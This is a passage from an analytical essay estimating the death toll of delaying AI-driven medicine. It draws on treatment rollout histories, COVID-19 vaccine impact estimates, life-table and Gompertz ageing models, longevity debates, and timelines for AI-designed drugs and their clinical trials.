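An analyst who suspects that a delay would change the rollout can model its start date and speed separately. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* does this for poorer countries. In one scenario they vaccinate at the same rate per person as rich countries, and in the other they start on the same date as rich countries but receive no more doses overall.

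Finally, some people never get the treatment and die with or without the delay to AI, so their deaths don't count toward its toll. If coverage levels off at 78%, the toll in the example falls from 49.6 million to 38.7 million. The toll also depends on who misses out. A programme that reaches 78% of patients but misses mostly the sickest prevents much less than 78% of the preventable deaths, and one that starts with the sickest can prevent more.

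### How fast treatments have spread

Combination therapy for HIV came into use in 1996. Fourteen years later, in 2010, 7.6 million of the 32.5 million people with the virus (23%) were on treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026). Coverage then rose to 47% in 2015, 68% in 2020 and 78% in 2025. Deaths from AIDS fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to 570,000 in 2025.

Treatment coverage is not always lowest in the poorest regions. In 2025, 85% of people with HIV in eastern and southern Africa were on treatment, slightly more than the 80% in western and central Europe and North America, while the Middle East and North Africa had 53%. Among children worldwide, the figure was only 55%. These estimates have wide margins of error. The global figure of 78%, for example, has a range of 59% to 94%. Coverage may not keep rising, since UNAIDS also reports that international funding fell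 18% in 2025, the largest drop in almost two decades.

The cure for hepatitis C has spread more slowly, although patients take the drugs for only about twelve weeks instead of for life. American regulators approved sofosbuvir, the drug that made short courses practical, in December 2013. WHO's *Efforts to eliminate hepatitis delivers gains but more action needed* (2026) puts the new treatment's start in 2015 and its cure rate at about 95%, but only 20% of patients have received it since then. At that pace of two percentage points a year, treating everyone would take 50 years. Annual deaths from hepatitis C have fallen by 12%, to 240,000 in 2024.

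Finding the patients is part of the difficulty, but WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026) also counts 11 million people who knew they had hepatitis C in 2024 and were still not on treatment. That year, 0.9 million people caught the virus, which offset part of the progress made by curing others.

COVID-19 vaccines were adopted much faster. The first dose outside a trial was given on 8 December 2020. A year later, 55.9% of the world's population had received at least one dose and 45.5% had received two, according to the figures used in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022). Among the countries the paper modelled, 68.8% of people in high-income ones had a full course by then, compared with 3.57% in low-income ones.

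The hepatitis B vaccine has been available since the 1990s, and babies need the first dose soon after birth to avoid catching the virus from their mothers. In WHO's African Region, only 17% of newborns got that dose in 2024, and 20 of the region's 47 countries had still not introduced the birth dose in 2025. EMJ's *Viral Hepatitis* gives a world average of 45% for the birth dose. It also reports that 76% of infants in the African Region get the full three doses, so many health services there can deliver the vaccine but don't reach babies right after birth.

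Deaths from hepatitis B rose by 17% between 2015 and 2024, to 1.1 million, even though most of the world's infants now get vaccinated. The people dying are mostly adults who caught the virus long ago, and vaccinating a baby prevents a death from liver disease decades later. For a vaccine like this, a(t) has to track the deaths prevented each year, which lag far behind the number of babies vaccinated.

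The last column of this table uses the shortcut for a one-year delay to show what part of the 49.6 million extra deaths would already have occurred if AI-derived treatments spread worldwide at each speed.

| Treatment and place | Available since | Coverage | Toll up to then |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV therapy, world | 1996 | 23% in 2010 | 12 million |
| HIV therapy, world | 1996 | 78% in 2025 | 39 million |
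| Hepatitis C cure, world | 2013 | 20% by 2024 | 10 million |
| COVID-19 vaccine, at least one dose, world | December 2020 | 56% after a year | 28 million |
| COVID-19 vaccine, full course, low-income countries | December 2020 | 3.6% after a year | 2 million |
| Hepatitis B birth dose, African Region | 1990s | 17% in 2024 | 8 million |

These estimates are rough, because they use coverage as a proxy for the share of preventable deaths prevented. Still, anyone who claims that a year's delay would cause fifty million deaths within a decade has to assume a rollout far faster than those for HIV or hepatitis C. Rich countries rolled out COVID-19 vaccines at close to that speed, but they did so in an emergency, with governments buying the doses.

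### How many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved

Vaccination against COVID-19 is probably the best-documented fast rollout in history, yet estimates of the deaths it prevented differ widely. Watson and colleagues estimate 14.4 million in the first year if they fit their model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths, or 19.8 million if they fit it to excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in a normal year). A Stanford team led by John Ioannidis estimates about 2.5 million for the whole of 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* summarises their paper, which appeared in *JAMA Health Forum* in July 2025.

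The disagreement is larger than the difference between the totals, because the Ioannidis estimate covers a longer period. More than half of the lives in that estimate were saved after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, when the first year of vaccination was nearly over. His team estimates that vaccination saved only about 1.1 million lives before Omicron, roughly a thirteenth of the lower of Watson and colleagues' figures.

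Watson and colleagues modelled the epidemic in each of 185 countries and territories, leaving out China. They used the deaths that occurred to estimate how many people each case would infect, at each point in the epidemic, if nobody were immune. They then ran the model again without vaccines, keeping those numbers the same. In the version based on excess deaths, 31.4 million people die that year without vaccines.

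The weak point is the assumption that the virus would have spread in the same pattern without vaccines. Britain relaxed its restrictions in 2021 because so many people had been vaccinated, but in the simulation without vaccines it relaxes them anyway. The researchers acknowledge this and say they made no adjustment because nobody can predict how governments and the public would have behaved. The assumption matters a great deal for rich countries, which account for 8.0 million of the 19.8 million lives saved. Those countries had about 2.5 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021, so without vaccines the total would have been over 10 million. It is hard to believe they would have kept reopening while that happened.

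Ioannidis and colleagues estimate the lives saved in each age group by multiplying four numbers: the number of people vaccinated, the share of them who would otherwise have caught the virus, the share of infections that kill, and the effectiveness of the vaccine against death. They don't simulate an epidemic. For example, for a million people over 70 living at home who were vaccinated before any infection and before Omicron, they assume that 20% would have caught the virus in that period, that 1.8% of those infections would have been fatal, and that the vaccine prevented 75% of the deaths. That makes 2,700 lives saved.

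The 20% is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. But even if every vaccinated person would otherwise have caught the virus before Omicron, the total for that period would rise only fivefold, to about 5.4 million. Also assuming perfect vaccines would raise it to about 7 million, still half of 14.4 million. So the two teams must also disagree substantially about how deadly the infection was, and Ioannidis and colleagues argue that the earlier model's fatality rates were too high.

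They also count only people who got the vaccine. Watson and colleagues include unvaccinated people who escaped infection because others were immune, and patients who lived because hospitals had room for them. These indirect effects make up about a fifth of the 19.8 million, so removing them would still leave 15.5 million.

Other estimates don't settle the matter. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports a study of all-cause deaths in 141 countries. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* finds more than 1.5 million deaths averted in 12 countries before mid-November 2021, more than the Ioannidis team finds for the whole world before Omicron. Their figure therefore looks low for that period, while the reopening assumption probably makes the Watson figures too high.

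The published margins of error capture little of this. Watson and colleagues got two results from the same model, changing only which death counts it had to match. The 95% intervals, 13.7 to 15.9 million and 19.1 to 20.4 million, don't overlap.

A similar gap exists within a single rich country with good records. *Quantifying the economic gains associated with COVID-19 vaccination in the Canadian population* estimates that vaccines prevented 524,000 deaths in Canada. An earlier analysis, which did not model how the virus spreads, estimated 30,900 over a similar period, about one-seventeenth as many.

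Estimating the effect of a cure for heart disease would avoid the worst of these problems, because one person's risk of a heart attack doesn't depend on whether other people are treated. But researchers studying COVID-19 vaccines could check one of their two curves against actual deaths, while anyone estimating the toll of a future delay has to model both.

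## Which deaths new medicine could prevent

The share of deaths that new medicine could prevent depends on what the medicine does. Delaying a cancer cure by a year would lead to far fewer deaths than delaying a treatment that makes old people young again by the same time. A treatment that only stops people ageing would prevent hardly any deaths in its first year.

### Curing one disease

In the 1970s, cancer caused nearly 18% of deaths in the United States, about 350,000 a year. *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?* (Keyfitz, 1977) calculates what would happen if those deaths stopped. Of 30,000 people saved in the first month, only about 24 would die of anything else before the month was over. But the survivors would grow older and reach ages at which many people die of heart disease. Once the population's age distribution had adjusted, the overall death rate would be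 only about 3% lower.

Demographers call this problem *competing risks* and measure it with a cause-deleted life table. An ordinary life table takes 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies today's chance of dying at each age until none are left. Their average age at death is the life expectancy. To delete cancer, demographers remove cancer deaths from the chance of dying at each age and recalculate the table. For American men at 1964 death rates, deleting cancer added 2.265 years, or 3% of life expectancy. In a population of constant size and age structure, the death rate equals one divided by life expectancy, so it falls by about the same percentage.

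Later tables give gains of a similar size. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) covers the American population, and *The effect of addressing the top 10 global causes of death* (Shahbazi, Moslehi and colleagues, 2025) covers the world. The largest gain is in *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019*, which removes all cardiovascular disease, including strokes, at once.

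| Disease eliminated | Population | Years added to life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | American men, 1964 | 2.3 |
| Cancer | United States, 1999–2001 | more than 3 |
| Cancer | China, 2019 | 2.7 |
| Heart disease | United States, 1999–2001 | almost 4 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | World, 2019 | 2.4 |
| Stroke | World, 2019 | 1.6 |
| All cardiovascular disease | China, 2019 | 8.1 |

These averages look small because they include everyone who would never have had the disease. In the American tables for 1999–2001, a newborn has a 31% chance of dying of heart disease, and eliminating heart disease adds almost four years to life expectancy. Dividing that gain by 31% gives about 13 years for each person saved. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* gives much lower estimates. It puts the gain from eliminating all cardiovascular disease at 2.87 years,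 and predicts that patients saved by stents or bypass surgery will die of something else "within a couple of years".

Part of the difference is that a stent doesn't cure heart disease. The rest arises because the tables treat causes of death as independent, which assumes that a person saved from a heart attack is as healthy as anyone else of the same age. Keyfitz thought this unlikely, since people saved from cancer would probably be more prone to other diseases, so he called his results upper limits. How the death is prevented also matters. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses the example of a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. Never smoking would also have lowered his risk of heart disease, but chemotherapy would not have changed it.

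Deaths from delay are those of people who die before the cure arrives, so 18% is the right share for Keyfitz's cancer example. The 3% is the lasting fall in the death rate after the cure, and a writer estimating how much life those people lose will need to allow for it.

Curing several diseases together adds more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each alone, because a person saved from cancer lives longer if heart disease has also been cured. Keyfitz also suggested that cancer and heart disease may be different results of the same ageing in the body's cells. If so, curing only one would achieve little, and researchers would do better to work on ageing itself.

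### Halting ageing

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that an adult's mortality hazard rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* says that it doubles about every eight years. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits the rule to American men in 2010–2019:

hazard = 0.000058 × e^(0.085 × age)

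The fit is good from age 40. The 0.085 means the hazard rises by about 9% with each year of age, since e^0.085 is 1.089.

A treatment that halts ageing would stop a person's annual risk of death from rising with age, but would not lower it. According to the life table in *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death*, an 85-year-old American has an 8.4% chance of dying before 86 and an average of 6.6 years left. Someone who stopped ageing at 85 would face that 8.4% risk every year and live about 12 more years on average, which is nearly twice as long but far short of the centuries people tend to associate with an end to ageing.

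The formula gives these results for men who stop ageing at different ages.

| Age at which ageing stops | Hazard per year from then on | Average years left | Average years left if treatment comes a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 246 | 226 |
| 65 | 1.5% | 69 | 63 |
| 75 | 3.4% | 29 | 27 |
| 85 | 8.0% | 13 | 12 |

If the treatment comes a year late, everyone stops ageing one year older, and their yearly risk of death is about 9% higher for the rest of their lives. The resulting deaths take a long time to appear. The next table shows the extra deaths from a one-year delay among one million men who are 75 when the treatment is due. For comparison, the last column assumes a treatment that lowers everyone's yearly risk to 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old.

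| Years since the treatment was due | Extra deaths if it halts ageing | Extra deaths if it reverses ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 34,200 |
| 10 | 20,100 | 34,000 |
| 30 | 30,700 | 33,500 |

In the first year, delaying a halting treatment causes only 4% as many deaths as delaying a reversing one. After thirty years, it has caused nearly as many. The difference in deaths with and without the delay then shrinks, because by that time most of the men have died in either case.

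Halting ageing would not prevent a fixed share of deaths. Among men, a one-year delay in halting ageing would cause extra deaths over ten years equal to about 70% of one year's ordinary deaths at age 65, 58% at 75 and about 37% at 85. These percentages apply only to deaths whose risk rises with age.

It is unclear whether the risk of death keeps rising as quickly after 80. Many studies have found that it rises more slowly, which would make a delay in treatment less harmful at those ages. But *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes that finding to faulty data, and the American life table shows no slowing at 85, where the chance of dying is 12% higher than at 84.

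A drug might also slow ageing without stopping it. *Extending life* (2002) argues that slowing human ageing as much as researchers can already slow it in rodents would add more healthy years than eliminating cancer, cardiovascular disease and adult-onset diabetes. That much slowing may be hard to achieve in people. Eating less greatly extends the lives of mice, but de Grey (2006) argues in *Modest and dramatic human life extension* that it adds roughly the same amount of time in every species studied, between six months and a year. If he is right, a drug that imitates a low-calorie diet would do very little for people.

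### Reversing ageing

Estimates near sixty million deaths a year depend on a treatment that makes old people young. Bostrom assumes one that would give everyone the same risk of dying as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That would prevent 58 million deaths, 91% of the total projected for 2026. He calls the assumption conservative because superintelligence might also prevent some of the remaining deaths.

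The assumption is optimistic for poor countries. A 20-year-old in a rich country owes a low risk of death to safe drinking water and ambulance services as well as to youth, and rejuvenation would not provide those services.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller success, in which people gain only 20 years on top of the 40 they have left, perhaps because ageing itself remains untreated. In his simple model, where the risk of death is the same at every age, that risk would fall from 2.5% a year to 1.67%. Deaths would drop by a third, or by 21 million a year at the 2026 level.

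### Deaths that research does not address directly

New medicine would not prevent most deaths from murder, car crashes and other violence or accidents. Better surgery would save some of the injured, and treatments that made the body younger would help people survive falls. These deaths reduce life expectancy more than their number suggests, because the victims are often young. In Keyfitz's figures for American men in 1964, preventing 1% of deaths from road crashes and other violence would have raised life expectancy slightly more than preventing 1% of cancer deaths.

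Many other people die of things that doctors already know how to prevent or cure. For example, clean water and a cheap solution of salt and sugar can prevent most deaths from diarrhoea. The results of Shahbazi and colleagues imply that eliminating diarrhoeal disease would add 1.2 years to life expectancy in WHO's African Region, about as much as eliminating ischaemic heart disease there. In the most developed countries it would add 0.03 years. Existing methods could also prevent many deaths of children under five, as well as deaths from hepatitis C among people who haven't received the cure.

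Adults in richer countries also die from causes that existing medicine can prevent. *The contribution of avoidable mortality to life expectancy differences and lifespan disparities* estimates that men in the newer member states of the European Union would gain 4 years of life, and women 1.7, if those countries had the same rates of avoidable death as the older members. Injuries account for 21% of the men's gain, while deaths from heart disease and stroke account for 42%, so many of those deaths were preventable with medicine already in use in the older member states. In the United States, men in the top 1% of earners live almost 15 years longer than men in the bottom 1%, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on lifespan.io. Smoking and diet explain some of that gap, but it could be narrowed without any new discovery.

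AI might still help these people by making deliveries cheaper or cars safer, and a vaccine that needs no refrigeration would reach more villages. An estimate can include such effects, but it should state them explicitly. Counting every child who dies of diarrhoea as a victim of slow research means assuming that a new remedy will reach families whom existing remedies have not reached.

It is hard to say what share of deaths remains once these are set aside. De Grey attributes two thirds of deaths to ageing. Non-communicable diseases account for about three quarters, but that group includes some diseases of the young and leaves out pneumonia in old people. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* classifies a disease as ageing-related if its burden rises with age. It warns that this doesn't imply that a single ageing process underlies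 those diseases, or that medicine could change the processes that do.

### Escape velocity

Nobody can yet reverse ageing in a person, but de Grey argues that the first treatments only need to be good enough to keep people alive until better ones arrive.

De Grey's threshold follows from the Gompertz rule. A woman's hazard rises by about 9% between one birthday and the next. If medicine lowers the hazard at every age by about as much over the same year, the two changes cancel, and she is no more likely to die at 71 than at 70, as if she had stopped ageing. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) puts the necessary fall at about 10% a year. If the hazard falls faster than that, people become less likely to die as they get older.

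For comparison, the world's age-standardised death rate has fallen by only about 1.5% a year since 1950. Medicine would have to improve more than six times as fast and keep that up indefinitely.

De Grey thinks it could, and his reasoning goes like this:

1. Ageing is an accumulation of damage in cells and tissues, of seven kinds, and the damage does little harm until there is a lot of it.
2. Suppose the first treatments remove about half of each kind, in people who would otherwise have 25 years to live. This makes them biologically 15 to 20 years younger.
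3. They then age at about half the normal speed, so it takes them 30 years to get back to where they started.
4. During those 30 years researchers improve the treatments, and the same people are rejuvenated again, probably by more than the first time.
5. The cycle repeats for as long as treatments improve faster than the remaining damage builds up.

De Grey concludes that people who benefit fully from the first treatments would live more than 1,000 years on average. Those who get them only just in time would gain 20 or 30 years, mostly in frail health. A short delay could therefore deprive someone near the borderline of almost all of those extra years. He suggests that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

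The argument depends most on the fourth step. De Grey supports it with the history of aircraft, computers and the fight against infectious disease, where steady improvement followed the first breakthrough. He admits that damage that resists the first treatments may be harder to repair, but he expects later improvements to outweigh this difficulty. Nobody can check whether they will before the first treatments exist. Aircraft are also an awkward precedent, because passenger jets fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

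His record on dates is mixed. In 2004 he thought that, with about $100 million a year, researchers would very likely triple the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice within ten years. No laboratory appears to have done it, though his forecast depended on that money. For people, his estimate ranged from at least 25 years to perhaps 100.

### The case that radical life extension is implausible

The best-known opponent of such hopes is the demographer Jay Olshansky. In 2024 he and three colleagues examined the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the countries where people live longest in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports their findings and several replies. Improvements in life expectancy have slowed markedly since 1990. At the death rates the team studied, an average of 5.1% of girls and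 1.8% of boys born now would reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys.

Olshansky and his colleagues also calculate that death rates at all ages would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89. The figure for men is close to the Gompertz rule, under which a cut of 8 or 9% adds about one year. The figure for women is about twice what the rule implies, so it's best not to base an estimate on it. A life expectancy of 110 would require a complete cure for most major causes of death.

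The replies mostly accept the data. Steven Austad, a biologist, called it a "well-researched compelling piece about the recent past". In 2000 he had bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 was already alive. He saw no reason to change his mind, because they had always agreed that he would need a breakthrough in the biology of ageing to win. De Grey objected to the title. He thinks the paper shows that people won't live much longer without such breakthroughs, but gives no reason to think them implausible. Matt Kaeberlein, another researcher on ageing, thinks that targeting ageing is necessary for large gains but may not be sufficient.

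Part of the disagreement is over what "radical" means. Olshansky's paper uses it for a gain of about three years of life expectancy per decade, while de Grey is talking about centuries. The paper says its limits "are not brick walls" and leave room for treatments that target ageing.

De Grey is right that a slowdown under existing medicine can't show what a different kind of medicine would do. But the slowdown is good evidence against expecting much from gradual improvements to existing treatments, and it makes curing single diseases look less impressive. Those who say that ageing is treatable still have to prove it, and their evidence comes almost entirely from animals.

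### Animals and people

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* lists three animal results that encourage its author: silencing one gene nearly doubled the lifespan of a worm, clearing out worn-out "senescent" cells lengthened animals' lives, and reprogramming, which turns adult cells partly back towards an earlier state, extended the remaining life of old animals. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by an expert in cancer cell biology, doubts that reprogramming or anything else now proposed will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body is so tightly integrated that it would be very hard to inhibit ageing without serious side effects.

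Trials in people can't settle this quickly. Suppose a drug stopped ageing in men of 70. After a year, the death rate among men taking it would be only about 8% lower than among those not taking it. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need to follow about 5,500 men for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction in deaths. A drug that only slowed ageing would need a much larger trial.

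Researchers therefore run small trials that measure outcomes other than lifespan. In 2025 the PEARL trial reported on rapamycin, a transplant drug that lengthens the lives of mice. Healthy older adults took it once a week for 48 weeks. The drug didn't reduce the fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. In January 2026 American regulators cleared Life Biosciences to try partial reprogramming in people for the first time. The patients have optic nerve diseases, and a trial of this kind mainly tests safety. So far, no trial appears to have shown that any treatment lengthens human life by slowing ageing.

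### A range for each case

These ranges assume that the treatment works and that everyone who needs it gets it. The death counts are for a one-year delay and are based on the UN's figure of 63.6 million deaths for 2026.

| What the medicine does | Share of a year's deaths | Extra deaths from a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cures cancer or heart disease alone | 15–30% | 10–19 million |
| Halts ageing, counting one year | about 3% | 2 million |
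| Halts ageing, counting ten years | 25–50% | 16–32 million |
| Reverses ageing | 65–90% | 41–57 million |

The first row uses American figures, ranging from 18% for cancer in the 1970s to 31% for heart disease around 2000. A cure for every non-communicable disease would raise the share to about 75%. The rows on halting ageing combine the results for men aged 65 to 85 with the assumption that between two thirds and three quarters of deaths are ageing-related. The range for reversing ageing runs from de Grey's two thirds to a figure close to Bostrom's assumption.

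A flat sixty million deaths would be 94% of those projected for 2026, which is above the top of the range even for reversing aging. To prevent that many, medicine would have to make everyone young, and AI would also have to prevent a good part of the world's accidents and violence.

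## How soon AI would produce cures, and how much of a delay reaches patients

The treatments in those ranges don't exist yet, so an estimate of the toll has to include a date for their arrival. The date matters because the UN expects annual deaths to keep rising. The estimate also has to include the pass-through, which is the share of a delay in AI that reaches patients.

### Amodei's five to ten years

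In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. He gave his reasons two years earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expects medicine to make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI, both there and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

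Both versions give the same dates, 2031 to 2036. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so on a fast schedule the cures were 7 to 12 years away. But the newer version allows no time for powerful AI to arrive, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, he still thought it was likely to be a year or two away. Adding five to ten years to that gives 2032 to 2038.

His argument goes like this:

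1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. It is usually a tool, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. A shortage of talent holds these discoveries back. The same few people often make several of them, and they often come years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes.
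3. Most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so many AI researchers could work on them at once.
4. AI that did everything biologists do, including directing experiments, could therefore make them at least ten times as fast.
5. A hundred times as fast is unlikely, because cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some discoveries have to wait for others.

The second step is the weakest. In 1990, CRISPR was one of thousands of odd facts about bacteria, and nothing marked it as worth a closer look. A cleverer researcher might have spotted it sooner, or might have had to try hundreds of dead ends first, each requiring slow experiments.

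Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. They point out that AI would probably keep improving after it matched the best human scientists, and that the extra thinking might find ways around the limits he lists. He thinks further improvement would matter less than they expect, because extra intelligence helps little when everyone is waiting for an experiment to finish. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

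Amodei says his list of likely cures is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and suggests that specialists from several fields write a better one together.

### What trials do to the date

Drugs also have to go through clinical trials. Amodei thinks trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. A drug that clearly works needs a smaller trial, and regulators approve it faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, for example, in nine months. Amodei assumes that each drug takes about one year from start to finish and that each disease takes "a few tries".

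In his June 2026 essay, though, Amodei says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory system, and warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload" it. The date of a cure depends heavily on which of those two figures is used. Suppose capable AI arrives in 2028 and finds a promising drug for some disease in 2029.

| | One year per drug | Seven and a half years per drug |
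|---|---|---|
| The first drug works | 2030 | 2036 or 2037 |
| The third drug works, each tried after the last one fails | 2032 | 2051 or 2052 |

The bottom right-hand figure is a worst case, since most drugs that fail do so before the end of testing. Companies can also test several drugs at once, and Amodei's argument relies on this. But what they learn from a failure helps only the next round.

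The COVID-19 vaccine trials are a poor guide to how fast trials of drugs for heart disease, dementia or ageing could go. The infection was so common that many participants caught it within months, so researchers soon knew whether the vaccines worked. In a trial of a drug to prevent dementia, researchers have to wait for participants to develop dementia, and in trials of ageing drugs the wait is even longer.

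Trials could be shorter if they measured something that changes sooner than the death rate. Amodei wants regulators to work out now what evidence would persuade them to accept such substitutes, or computer simulations in place of some animal tests. Regulators would still need proof that a substitute predicts how long people live, and nobody yet has that proof for ageing.

### Hassabis and the sceptics

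Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He said in April 2025 that there was a good chance AI could help cure or prevent many diseases, perhaps within ten years, according to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*. "Many diseases" is a weaker claim than Amodei's "most major diseases", and it could be true without much effect on the number of deaths.

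Fortune (2026) reports his belief that simulating drugs on computers could make discovering them "1,000 times more efficient". But discovery is only part of developing a drug, which can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). If trials and approval take seven or eight of those years, AI that did all the earlier work almost instantly would only cut the total by about half.

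According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Hassabis told a podcast that he expects Isomorphic's complete drug-design system to be ready in five to ten years, and that regulation is the harder problem. If the system is ready between 2031 and 2036 and trials still take seven or eight years, the first drugs it designs will reach patients between about 2038 and 2044. Isomorphic's earlier drugs could arrive sooner. In February 2026, the company hoped to start testing cancer drugs in people by the end of the year, so at the usual pace the first could be approved in about 2034.

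In August 2026 Hassabis announced that he would spend more of his time at Isomorphic. *Cure all disease (2026)* quotes him as saying it was time for AI to prove its value by helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer". A few months earlier, Reid (2026), in *Only a Constellation of Stars*, had called the company's promise to "solve all disease" the latest in 55 years of such promises from respected institutions. None of them led to a cure-all, though most led to some useful, ordinary progress. Reid also notes that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion partly because of its promise.

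That record is a good reason to doubt the dates, and Hassabis and Amodei both run companies that benefit when investors believe them. But the earlier promises mostly relied on more money for human researchers, so they are weaker evidence about AI that can do the research itself, if anyone builds it.

Singh (2026), who works on AI in pharmaceutical research, takes a position between the two in *AI in drug discovery*. He thinks AI already speeds up the early stages, but he sees no sign yet that it makes drugs more likely to succeed in patients. He adds that drug companies seem to agree. In several partnerships announced at $5 billion or more in 2025, the buyer paid 2% up front and owed the rest only if the drugs did well.

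### The record of AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Several were in late-stage trials.

Drugs go through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and about 33% of the drugs tested move on. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30% of drugs pass. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 6% of drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

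| Drug | Condition | Stage in October 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3 | Results in about October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Phase 3 | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Mprosevir | COVID-19 | Conditional approval in China | None |
| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed in an early trial | None |

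Zasocitinib is the closest to American approval. In two Phase 3 trials reported by Takeda (2026), the company that owns it, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill. In a later trial against Sotyktu, a rival newer than apremilast, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

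It is debatable whether the compound Nimbus discovered counts as an AI drug. The company combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research told an interviewer that he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so if the FDA approves it in early 2027, it will have taken about seven years, the same as an ordinary drug.

Rentosertib has a better claim because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Singh says that getting from the protein to a drug ready for safety tests took 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports on a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start,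 while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, since the disease scars the lungs and usually kills, but the trial was small and short.

The first patient in the Phase 3 trial took the drug in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval to take three to four years from then if things go well. Each patient takes the drug for 52 weeks, yet the results are not due for 37 months. Much of the difference is probably the time needed to find 320 patients with a rare disease at 47 Chinese hospitals. The two asthma trials of GB-0895 need 786 people each, and enrolment alone is expected to take more than two years. Better software for finding patients might speed up enrolment, but the small number of people with a rare disease would still limit it.

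Mprosevir was much quicker, taking three and a half years from discovery to the end of its trials, according to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. AI had a limited part in finding it. A laboratory method cut 49 billion compounds to a little over a hundred, an AI model picked nine of those in a few days, and the team selected the drug from the nine. Development was also quick partly because patients with mild COVID-19 recover or get worse within days.

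Bilodeau reports that AI-designed drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage might not last into later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety. A safe drug can still target the wrong protein, and that mistake usually shows up only in Phase 2 or 3.

Any drug in Phase 3 now had to start years ago, so all these drugs come from earlier and narrower AI than Amodei has in mind. They are weak evidence of how fast a much better AI could find drugs, but better evidence of how long it takes to test one. Judging by them, a drug that capable AI discovers in 2028 would reach patients in about 2035 under today's rules. Curing most major diseases by 2031 would require trials to become much faster almost immediately.

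### When a year's delay costs patients a year

Long trials make cures arrive later, but whether trials take one year or twenty, a one-year delay in AI still delays cures by a full year if the length of trials stays the same. For example, if treatments arrive eight years after capable AI, delaying AI from 2030 to 2031 delays treatments from 2038 to 2039.

The share of a delay that reaches patients falls below 100% only when treatments are held up by something whose timing doesn't depend on AI. For example, trials of AI-designed drugs might need hospitals and staff that won't be in place until 2033.

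| Capable AI has drugs ready in | Trials start in | Delay in AI | Delay for patients | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2033 | none | none | |
| 2031 | 2033 | 1 year | none | 0% |
| 2033 | 2033 | 3 years | none | 0% |
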